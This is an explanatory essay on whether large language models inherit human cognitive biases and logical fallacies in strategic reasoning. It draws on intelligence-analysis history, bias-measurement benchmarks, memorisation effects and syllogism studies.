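# Do language models inherit human biases and fallacies in strategic reasoning?

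## Human errors in strategic reasoning and how a language model could acquire them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of human writing. People make systematic errors of judgement, and some of the most damaging have occurred in strategic reasoning, which means choosing an action when the outcome also depends on what an opponent or partner chooses. Showing that language models make the same errors would not be enough to show that they learned them from human writing.

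The CIA made such an error in October 1973. On 6 October it sent Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, an assessment that war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it was under way. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, who spent half a century at the agency as an analyst, manager and teacher, reconstructs the failure. The analysts had seen both armies mobilise, but they took the movements for exercises or for precautions against an Israeli attack. They did so because they believed that shrewd authoritarian rulers do not start wars they will lose badly, and that Egypt needed several years to rebuild the air force Israel had all but destroyed in 1967. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, encouraged that belief while planning to counter Israeli aircraft with Soviet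 surface-to-air missiles. A supervisor of the military analysts recalled a decade later that the team had put off the alarm until it saw one sign, then another, then a third, and that by the time it saw the third, "the war was under way."

Davis's name for the error is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or favouring evidence that fits what one already believes.

### Bias, fallacy and the standards for each

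A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect the answer. A logical fallacy is an inference whose conclusion does not follow from its premises. The 1973 case involved a bias without a fallacy. The analysts reasoned, in outline, that Egypt would not attack before it had rebuilt its air force, that it had not rebuilt it, and that it would therefore not attack yet. The conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise was false, and the bias lay in how the analysts treated the evidence against it. Someone who argued that armies mobilise before they attack, that Egypt had mobilised, and that Egypt must therefore be about to attack would have reached the right conclusion through a fallacy, because armies also mobilise for exercises.

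A bias is a systematic error, so a single bad estimate is not enough to establish one. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) uses the term when errors are more likely in one direction than the other. According to a chapter on intelligence analysis published by the CIA (1999), experiments on bias describe tendencies of groups and cannot predict how a particular person will think. The chapter also compares biases to optical illusions, which still deceive people who know about them.

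Logic supplies the standard for fallacies. For many biases the standard is probability. Richards Heuer, who wrote that chapter, has an example from the Vietnam War. A fighter attacks an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. Tests show that this pilot tells Cambodian from Vietnamese fighters correctly 80% of the time. In that area 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% Cambodian. A common answer is that the attacker was Cambodian with a probability of 80%. Bayes' rule, which combines the report with the prior share of each type, gives

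P(Cambodian | report) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41,

so the plane was more probably Vietnamese. People who answer 80% have ignored the base rate, the share of each type in the area.

Choices can also be judged by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's worth times its probability. Kahneman and Renshon recount an experiment with two problems. In one, a player has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage and must decide beforehand whether to take a sure $30 there or an 80% chance of $45. In the other, the player chooses between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The two problems offer the same choice, since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the $45 option has the higher expected value in both ($9.00 against $7.50). Yet 74% of people preferred the $30 in the staged version, while 58% preferred the $45 in the other. Theories of rational choice allow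 any consistent attitude to risk, including a preference for the safer $30, but they do not allow a preference that changes with the description. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by asking two versions of one question and calculating a bias score from the difference between the answers.

Few strategic questions have a known right answer, as these problems do. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, confines the term "bias" to tasks with a computable right answer, such as a Bayesian probability or the validity of an inference. Kahneman and Renshon, writing about war, have no such answers to check against, so they rely on the opinion of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer, or on the later view of historians, which they concede hindsight may distort. A model that gets the fighter problem wrong has clearly made an error, but whether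 it has overestimated the threat from a rival's mobilisation depends on an observer's judgment.

### What scholars of strategy and intelligence have catalogued

Before most of the laboratory evidence existed, the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, and do so more strongly when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. He also proposed that they more often err by keeping an established view too long than by dropping it too soon. Jervis drew on an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with reversed suit colours, and sometimes mistook them at first for ordinary cards.

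Heuer brought the later psychology to working analysts in articles from 1978 to 1986 that circulated inside the CIA and were later collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). The habits the book warns against include mirror-imaging, or projection, which means assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Expertise offers only weak protection against it. The CIA analysts who misjudged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had studied Soviet leaders for years. According to Davis, they filled the gaps in their knowledge with what would have made sense to an American. They learned only afterwards that Khrushchev had thought it safer to defy Washington than to deny the Soviet military a response to the American nuclear lead.

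The table gives the main errors with an example of each. The last seven rows correspond to Kahneman and Renshon's own list.

| Error | What goes wrong | Military or diplomatic example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for a belief outweighs evidence against it | In November 1989 CIA experts were explaining to President Bush why the Berlin Wall would not fall soon when an aide suggested turning on the television | Bruce |
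| Projection (mirror-imaging) | One assumes that an opponent thinks as one does oneself | In 1977 many US officials dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site because they saw no enemy the bomb could serve against | Heuer |
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | Students who started from 10% put Africa's share of United Nations members at 25% on average; those who started from 65% put it at 45% | Heuer |
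| Availability | Ease of recall stands in for probability | US leaders weighing intervention in Vietnam thought readily of failed appeasement in the 1930s and of success in Korea | Heuer |
| False pattern | Chance events look like design | Londoners chose where to live by theories about German bombing, though the hits fell almost at random | Heuer |
| Overrated influence | One exaggerates one's own effect on others | Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, US analysts expected the threat of sanctions to prevent them | Heuer |
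| Positive illusions | One overrates one's abilities and prospects | In an experimental wargame, players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident | Kahneman and Renshon |
| Fundamental attribution error | An opponent's acts seem to flow from character, not circumstances | Political activists in five Middle Eastern countries put their adversaries' hostile acts down to disposition | Kahneman and Renshon |
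| Illusion of transparency | One thinks one's intentions are obvious to others | Washington thought China could not feel threatened by the advance to the Yalu River in the Korean War; China sent in almost 800,000 troops | Kahneman and Renshon |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | In disarmament talks a state feels a 10% cut in its own arsenal more than the same cut in its rival's | Kahneman and Renshon |
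| Escalation of commitment | One puts more into a failing course because one has already spent much on it | Leaders who are losing a war fight on for a slim chance of escape | Kahneman and Renshon |
| Pseudo-certainty | A conditional advantage passes for a certain one | Israeli hawks stressed the Sinai's value in a war with Egypt and neglected that returning it might prevent one | Kahneman and Renshon |
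| Reactive devaluation | An offer loses value because a rival makes it | Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when they thought the Palestinians had written it | Kahneman and Renshon |

Kahneman and Renshon argue that nearly all the biases on their list favour hawkish views, so leaders find hawkish advisers more persuasive than their arguments deserve. However, they noticed the pattern by chance while drawing up the list, found no deep reason for it, and relied mostly on experiments unrelated to conflict. They also grant that suspicion is sometimes correct, and that more politicians in the 1930s should have attributed Hitler's conduct to his character. Researchers can still test for this pattern in language models. If models have absorbed these biases, their advice in a simulated crisis should lean towards suspicion and force.

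Jervis was more cautious about calling mistaken judgments distortions or biases. A nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can cast the same image on the retina of someone looking with one eye, and nobody calls the wrong guess a bias. Evidence about another state's intentions is usually that ambiguous, and often deceptive as well. Being right also does not show that someone reasoned with an open mind. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill did not reconsider each Nazi action to see whether the appeasers explained it better. This complicates any test of a language model, because a model that discounts one odd report against a well-supported view may be reasoning soundly.

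### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t.

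That sum does not favour sound inferences over bad ones. If people who write about military movements tend to jump from "they are mobilising" to "it is an exercise", a model has to reproduce that mistake to predict their sentences well. It also has to predict the sentences of careful writers and of textbooks that explain the fighter problem. So the model can learn both the mistake and its correction from pretraining, and the wording of a question can influence which of them appears in its answer.

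Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions and example answers, and on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they preferred. Developers have also trained many recent systems, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate thinking before they answer.

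A model's architecture is the design of its network, as distinct from what the network has learned. Most language models are transformers, in which each token takes in information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they seem. In the usual design, a rule called causal masking lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. An intelligence report at the top of a prompt can therefore affect how the model processes every later report, but not the other way around.

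### Inheritance and its rivals

The inheritance hypothesis holds that a model makes human errors because it was trained on human text. Huang and colleagues suggest that because biases pervade human writing, a model that learns the statistical patterns of that writing may also pick up people's reasoning shortcuts. The hypothesis requires only that the errors leave a trace in what people write, not that the model have anything like a human mind. That trace would mix causes that psychologists distinguish. An estimate written for a president may lean one way because its drafters relied on a mental shortcut or because they knew what the president hoped to read, but the sentence in the pretraining text is the same in either case.

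Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, state more firmly that models inherit biases from pretraining text, which they list as one of three root causes of bias. The second is the architecture, which can favour information because of its position, whatever the training text contains. The third is human feedback, which they say amplifies biases because the raters are themselves biased. An error that arose from ratings would be human in origin but would not have come from the pretraining text. The wording of the question also matters, since the survey reports that models can give different answers to logically equivalent prompts. An apparent bias may therefore be a reaction to one phrase and disappear when the prompt is paraphrased.

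Any of these causes could make a model err in the same direction and under the same conditions as people, so the resemblance alone does not show which one is responsible. For example, language models tend to pick whichever option comes first, as survey researchers have also found with human respondents. Huang and colleagues gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three models from 2024, which chose the first option 77 to 79% of the time, against 37% expected by chance. They class this among the biases that arise from training, including human feedback, while Song and colleagues attribute order effects to the architecture. The percentages are consistent with both explanations and with inheritance from text.

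Knowing why people make an error also doesn't help much to explain why a model makes it. Kahneman and Renshon note that leaders who persist in a lost war often do so partly because they would personally fare badly if they gave up. A model doesn't face those consequences, so the same motive cannot explain why it might also recommend fighting on. It may instead be repeating arguments such leaders made, or following a cue in the prompt.

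To tell the causes apart, researchers have to vary each one. Suppose a model reads a file of reports like those of October 1973, with the names changed, and sticks to the first report's view that the troops are on exercise. If the report's position is responsible, moving it to the end should make the model less likely to stick to that view. If a phrase in the question is responsible, rewording it should have the same effect. If the raters caused the error, the model should show less of it before fine-tuning. If the model inherited the error from its pretraining text, changing that text should change the error. Testing this directly means training a model again on different text, which costs far more than asking another question.

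## How a bias is measured in a language model

Because retraining a model is expensive, researchers usually look for biases by questioning a finished one. They ask it two versions of a question and compare the answers. The treatment prompt includes a feature meant to trigger the bias, which the control prompt leaves out.

### Control and treatment prompts

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, out of such pairs. It covers 30 biases, each with 200 business-decision scenarios drawn from eight management jobs in each of 25 industry groups. Each scenario has five variants, for a total of 30,000 tests. The researchers wrote one pair of templates for each bias and had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in the details. They checked 300 of the tests by hand and found three with flaws that could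 affect the result.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reproduces one of the anchoring items. The model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who has to set aside part of the testing equipment for a new protocol. The question in the control prompt is "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment prompt adds another question before it, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" In both versions the model picks one of 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Since the order of the options also affects models' answers, Malberg and colleagues reversed it in a random half of their tests.

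Other biases are tested with different pairs of versions. For confirmation bias, the model is given a proposal and a list of arguments against it, and must say how many of the arguments are relevant. The two versions differ in whether the model has already decided on the proposal. For escalation of commitment, the model learns that a past decision was probably wrong and says how willing it is to change it. The versions differ in whether the model or someone else made the decision. This tests whether the model sticks to a decision more when the decision was its own. A model could pass this test and still keep spending on a failing project because of what it had already spent, so two studies that report on "escalation of commitment" may have measured different things.

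The benchmark's human direction, the direction in which each manipulation moves people, comes from earlier psychological research, not from people who answered the same items. A positive result therefore means that a model errs in the same direction as people in that research. It does not show that people would answer the semiconductor question similarly.

### The bias score

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of whether longer reasoning removes biases, scores items from this benchmark with the formula

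s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1).

Each mean is the average option number the model chose over several answers to one version. There are n options, so the largest possible shift is n − 1. The factor k is 1 if the human bias would raise the option number and −1 if it would lower it. The score s runs from −1 to 1 and is positive whenever the model's answers shift in the same direction as the human bias.

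Suppose that a model's control answers to the semiconductor question average 5 and its treatment answers average 7. Option 1 stands for 0% and option 11 for 100%, so the model has gone from allocating 40% of the equipment to allocating 60%. An anchor of 74% should pull the answer up from 40%, so k = 1, and

s = 1 × (7 − 5) / (11 − 1) = 0.2.

The anchor shifted the model's answers by a fifth of the scale, in the same direction as the human bias. If the treatment answers had averaged 3, the score would have been −0.2.

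Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by the larger answer instead of by n − 1, so answers of 5 and 7 score 2/7, or about 0.29. A two-step shift scores higher at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Going from 1 to 3 scores 0.67, while going from 9 to 11 scores 0.18. Kraishan's formula gives 0.2 in all three cases. The two formulas agree on the direction of a bias, but the sizes of their scores are not comparable between the studies.

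Using their own formula, Malberg and colleagues found an average anchoring score of 0.39 across 20 models, and only one model scored below zero.

### Sign and size

Researchers who want a single figure for how biased a model is can drop the minus signs and average the scores, but this hides whether a bias matches the human one or reverses it. For example, people tend to sell investments that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. In tests by Malberg and colleagues, the models on average strongly preferred to sell the investment that had fallen. Without its minus sign, that score would look like strong evidence that models share the human bias.

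A signed average can also mislead. If a model scores 0.4 on half of the items and −0.4 on the other half, its average is zero even though the irrelevant feature shifted every answer. So a report needs both the signed average, which shows whether the errors resemble human ones, and the average absolute score, which shows how much the model reacts to things it should ignore.

The average absolute score also needs a baseline, because random variation alone can raise it above zero. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked options at random. Its signed scores were close to zero for every bias, but its average absolute score was 0.54. The real models scored between 0.32 and 0.41, so a ranking by absolute score would have rated the dummy as the most biased.

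A score near zero does not always mean sound judgement. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama with 1 billion parameters, was among those with surprisingly low scores, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests.

### Familiar questions and memorised answers

Many classic experiments on human judgement are famous, so a model's pretraining text probably includes both the questions and the explanations. The model may then give the right answer without being able to solve similar problems.

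In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model from TypeSafe. Jev answers a written question by giving a probability for each answer on a fixed list, rather than by writing a reply. The most probable answer is its choice. The researchers collected 41,500 responses in the autumn of 2026. More than half came from a test of racial and gender bias in car prices, and the rest from trick questions and tests of five cognitive biases.

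One of those tests used the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). The classic problem describes a person and asks which is more probable, that she has a certain occupation or that she has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. Many people choose the second because it fits the description better. Jev chose the correct answer in all 500 responses to the classic problem. On an adapted version with the same logical structure, it chose the wrong answer in all 500 responses and put over 97% of the probability on that answer.

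They then ran 30 more conjunction tasks, which varied in subject, wording, language and how plausible the added detail was. Across 15,000 further responses, Jev broke the rule 54% of the time. It was always right on eleven tasks and always wrong on nine. On two tasks, reversing the order of the answers took it from always wrong to always right.

Memorisation would explain why Jev did so well on the famous version, but Imperatrice and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. Some of their other results count against a simple version of that explanation. Jev also answered three adapted trick questions correctly every time, and it could hardly have memorised all eleven of the new conjunction tasks that it always got right. The contrast does show that a perfect score on the classic problem is very weak evidence of how Jev will handle another one.

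Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, looked for the same effect in models from eight developers that were on the market in the first half of 2026. They rewrote well-known probability puzzles with different stories. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the originals, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the rewritten versions. The drop is only a rough measure of memorisation. It may be too small because some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, or too large because a new story can make a puzzle harder to follow.

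Their altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle is more informative because the memorised answer is wrong there. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep that a billionaire would pay a great deal to get back. The contestant wants the valuable sheep, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. The host picks at random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, opens it and reveals the ordinary one.

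There are three equally likely cases. If the contestant first picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the chance of that was one half, and if the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, it was zero. Bayes' rule gives

P(valuable sheep | ordinary sheep shown) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3,

so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch".

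Most people who meet the original puzzle see no reason to switch, so the models' error is more likely to come from the many texts that explain why switching is right than from the usual human mistake. If so, the models inherited the error from human writing even though people don't usually make it.

### Shifts that the chosen answer hides

A bias score based on chosen answers detects a bias only if it changes the model's choice. Imperatrice and colleagues could also detect smaller shifts, because Jev returns its probabilities. In their sunk-cost test, the model decided whether to invest in an unattractive project, and in one condition it was told that a lot of money had already been spent on it. In all 2,000 responses, Jev refused to invest, so its choices showed no sunk-cost bias. But with the earlier spending mentioned, the probability it gave to investing rose from 1% to between 6% and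 7% in the original version of the task, and from zero to about 9% in an adapted one.

The framing test produced larger shifts. Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, and the question described the outcomes as either gains or losses. In the classic human experiment, 72% of people took the certain option when the outcomes were described as gains and 22% when they were described as losses. Jev took it 100% and 97% of the time, so its choices hardly changed. But the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In the adapted version, Jev chose the certain option every time, and the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points, the reverse of the human effect. The two shifts average 12 points in the human direction when their signs are kept, and 22 points when only their sizes are counted.

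A third test addressed a weakness of the semiconductor question. An employee whose manager asks about allocating "more than 74%" might reasonably take the figure as a hint about what is normal, which would make it relevant. This time the anchor was the sum of two dice, mentioned before a description of a shoplifting case. Jev then assessed the shoplifter's sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The average sentence, weighted by Jev's probabilities, was 0.3 months longer after a sum of 9 than after a sum of 3. In the experiment that inspired the test, the same two numbers shifted the sentences people proposed in the same direction by 2.5 months, about eight times as much.

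Such shifts matter when software acts on the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues imagine a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer is the same. Malberg and colleagues ran their models at a setting that makes them give the most probable answer almost every time, so their scores could miss changes like this. They suggest using probabilities in future work. Averaging repeated answers at a more random setting, as Kraishan does, captures part of the difference.

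### Scenarios as the unit of evidence

Asking a model the same question 500 times takes little effort and produces impressive totals. The 500 correct answers to the classic conjunction problem show that Jev's accuracy on that exact prompt is above 99%, but they provide almost no evidence about conjunction problems in general, as the results on the adapted version showed.

The same goes for the 15,000 responses to the 30 further tasks. If they were independent, the 95% margin of error around the 54% would be less than one percentage point. But responses to the same scenario resemble each other, and survey statisticians have a standard correction for that. With m calls on each scenario, N calls in total are worth only

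N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between scenarios and not between calls on the same scenario. If ρ is 0, every call counts in full, and if ρ is 1, only the number of scenarios counts. For Jev, 20 of the 30 scenarios gave the same result in every call, which puts ρ at 0.7 or higher. With m = 500, the 15,000 responses are then worth about 43 independent ones at most, and the margin of error is around 15 points or more. Even that figure treats the 30 tasks as a random sample of conjunction problems, although the researchers wrote them deliberately to differ from one another.

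Narrowing that margin would take more scenarios, because more calls would barely help. Kraishan therefore treats the item as the unit of evidence, so a study with 12,350 calls rests on 30 items, five for each bias. The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues is much better in this respect, with 200 scenarios per bias, but all 200 come from a single pair of templates and concern business decisions. A flaw in the template for confirmation bias would affect all 200 of its scenarios. Results about marketing budgets also may not apply to troop movements.

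### Disputes over what counts as an error

So far the standard has been consistency, meaning that a model's answer should not change when only an irrelevant feature of the question changes. Some items in the benchmark need a stronger standard. To test loss aversion, Malberg and colleagues offer a choice between a sure gain, say $100, and a coin toss in which the model would either lose $100 or win more than $200. The two versions of the question differ only in the order of the options, and a model that keeps choosing the sure gain counts as loss-averse. This result therefore depends entirely on the claim that the coin toss is the better choice.

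That claim doesn't hold for every payoff the design allows. A toss that pays $250 has an expected value of 0.5 × $250 − 0.5 × $100 = $75, less than the sure $100. The toss has the higher expected value only if it pays more than $300. If it pays less, a model that correctly chooses the higher expected value will be scored as loss-averse. Even when the toss pays more than $300, a model may still choose the sure gain because of general risk aversion, which theories of rational choice permit.

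Expected value may also be the wrong standard. Some psychologists judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. A rule that looks irrational in a single bet may be sensible for someone who has to survive many of them. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of a decision-maker who makes a long series of choices and could at some point fall into a catastrophic state. The best policy weighs losses more heavily than equal gains, especially near the catastrophic state but to some extent even far from it. A government that one lost war could destroy is in a similar position, so a language model that advises it to turn down a gamble with a favourable expected value hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

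Not everyone agrees that loss aversion is an error, and it is also unclear how loss-averse people are. Researchers express the strength of loss aversion as λ, the weight a person gives a loss relative to an equal gain, so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, estimate λ from coin tosses with a fixed gain of $6 and losses of different sizes. Someone who accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and they use the midpoint, 1.35, as the estimate.

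They also note that researchers dispute whether people are loss-averse on average, and cite three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier experiments. The first covered 150 studies and estimated λ at 1.96, meaning that a loss weighs almost twice as much as a gain of the same size. The second covered 17 studies and estimated it at 1.31. The third, co-authored by Yechiam, reanalysed the data from the first. For lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order, it found a λ of 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1.

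Studies of language models often take one side of this dispute without saying so. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) sets the human value at 2.25 and accepts a range from 2.00 to 2.50. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a human value of about 2 and reports values both above and below 1 for the models. One of these models, Grok 4.3, has a λ of 1.08, so it almost entirely lacks a strong human bias if the human value is 2.25, but matches people nearly exactly if the human value is 1.07.

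## Logical fallacies: do models err where people err?

People disagree about whether loss aversion is an error, but deductive logic has a firmer standard for what counts as one. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the argument is about. Psychologists have used that standard since the early 20th century to record people's errors in inference, so researchers can compare a model's errors with human ones for each form of argument.

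### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject a valid one because its conclusion is not. For example, many people accept that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. This does not follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept that if all students read and some readers are professors, then some students are professors, although this argument has the same form.

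Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to people and to five early models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. The people and all five models judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. On much easier inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, neither people nor models were significantly less accurate when the right answer was absurd. Models tuned to follow instructions were not consistently more or less biased than models that had only been pretrained, which is evidence against human ratings being the main source of belief bias in these models.

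Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, studied which errors remain without the influence of prior beliefs. They used syllogisms, arguments with two premises that relate three terms, and chose terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They compared the answers of four sizes of PaLM 2, tested after pretraining only, with those of 139 people. A conclusion follows from 27 of the 64 possible pairs of premises. On those 27 pairs, the best model was right about 75% of the time and people about 50%.

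One of the hardest pairs is "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, which is wrong because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% of the human answers gave the valid conclusion, that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists. The three fallacies that people committed most confidently also stood out in the models' answers. But the larger models solved several syllogisms that most people get wrong. They also almost never answered "nothing follows", the correct answer for the other 37 pairs, while people gave that answer far more often. Eisape and colleagues therefore found "only partial support" for the idea that models copy the errors in human text.

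By late 2025 the best models made hardly any errors on syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, half of them with nonsense words in place of real terms. They measured belief bias as accuracy where logic and belief agree minus accuracy where they conflict. It averaged 10.8 percentage points across the models, but was below two points for the four most accurate (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B), each of which was right at least 99% of the time. The scores ranged from 46.9 points for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to −13.7 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was more accurate where logic and belief conflicted.

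Those extreme scores probably have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made the two sets of problems lopsided. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments on which logic and belief agree are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 on which they conflict. A model that called every argument invalid without reading it would score

64/82 − 20/78 ≈ 0.78 − 0.26 = 0.52,

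a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing that, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma accepted 93% of them and many invalid ones too, which pushes the score the other way. The results for the top four models are safe from this objection, because they made too few errors of any kind.

The organisers of a 2026 competition at SemEval, a workshop on language processing, avoided the problem by balancing 960 syllogisms across the four combinations of validity and believability. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries, they divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + c), where c is the size of the content effect, so a system that relied on believability lost points even if it was usually right. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), used a language model only to translate each argument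 into logical symbols and a theorem-proving program to check its validity, so believability could affect only the translation.

Asking a model to reason step by step is a less reliable remedy. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the written reasoning often ended in the same biased verdict as a direct answer, even though the prompt told the model to ignore plausibility. In one case the model judged an argument's validity by the fact that birds aren't cows. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) attributes this bias to overlap in how models represent validity and plausibility. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to separate the two, the bias shrank and accuracy rose. This explains how a model produces belief bias, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the overlap from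 human text.

### Choosing evidence for a rule

Another classic problem is closer to an analyst's work because it involves choosing which evidence to look for. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but far more choose 3 than 7.

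Choosing the 3 may reflect confirmation bias, since that card can fit the rule but never refute it, or matching bias, the habit of picking whatever the rule mentions. A negative rule separates the two explanations. If the rule is that a card with a D does *not* have a 3, someone who matches still picks D and 3, which is now correct, while someone who looks for confirmation picks D and 7. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' errors on the card task fit matching bias better than confirmation bias. So a model that fails this task has not necessarily shown the confirmation bias that misled the CIA in 1973.

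Models also don't always make the same mistakes as people. When Lampinen and colleagues had people and models choose exactly two cards, both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. But the models made fewer matching errors than people and more often picked a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F. The size of that difference depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' probabilities.

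### The erotetic theory of reasoning

These experiments compare errors one problem at a time. The erotetic theory of reasoning, which the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues developed, predicts which errors people will make. "Erotetic" means "to do with questions". The theory holds that people treat information as raising a question, keep the possible answers in mind, and use whatever they learn next to settle the question as directly as they can. This usually works, but it sometimes makes them drop a possible answer too early.

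A card problem illustrates the theory. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people say yes. According to the theory, they get there in three steps:

1. The either-or statement raises a question: is this the situation with Mary's ace and someone's king, or the one with John's queen and someone's jack?
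2. "Sally has a king" sounds like an answer. It matches the king in Mary's situation and nothing in John's, so they drop John's.
3. Only Mary's situation is left, and it includes an ace, so they conclude that Mary has an ace.

But suppose John has a queen, Mary has a jack, Sally has a king and nobody has an ace. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid. The either-or statement does not rule out a king in John's situation.

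An analyst reading intelligence reports could make the same error. Suppose the analyst knows that a division is either about to attack and has brought up field hospitals, or on exercise and has brought up umpires. The analyst then learns that field hospitals are in place. Concluding that an attack is coming would be a mistake, because a division on exercise could have brought field hospitals as well as umpires.

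The theory also explains how people avoid the error. Someone who asks whether Sally could also have a king in John's situation will consider a version of that situation that fits the second premise, and so won't discard it. Koralus calls a conclusion stable, or in "erotetic equilibrium", if no further question would overturn it, and has proved that such conclusions meet the usual standards of logic and probability. Correct inferences use the same steps. From "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", people conclude that there is a king, and further questions don't change that conclusion.

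If sound and unsound everyday reasoning use the same steps, a model could inherit human fallacies even from text in which people mostly reason correctly. Removing bad arguments from its pretraining text would not necessarily remove the fallacies.

### Two tests on language models

In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) gave three generations of OpenAI models 61 problems from a book on the theory, including versions of the D-and-3 card task and the conjunction problem. They posed each problem both as an open question about what follows and as a question about whether the theory's predicted conclusion follows. They counted an answer as a human-like fallacy if it was wrong and the theory predicted it.

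| Share of the 61 problems | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like fallacy, open question | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Human-like fallacy, yes-or-no question | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Correct, open question | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Correct, yes-or-no question | 48% | 52% | 72% |

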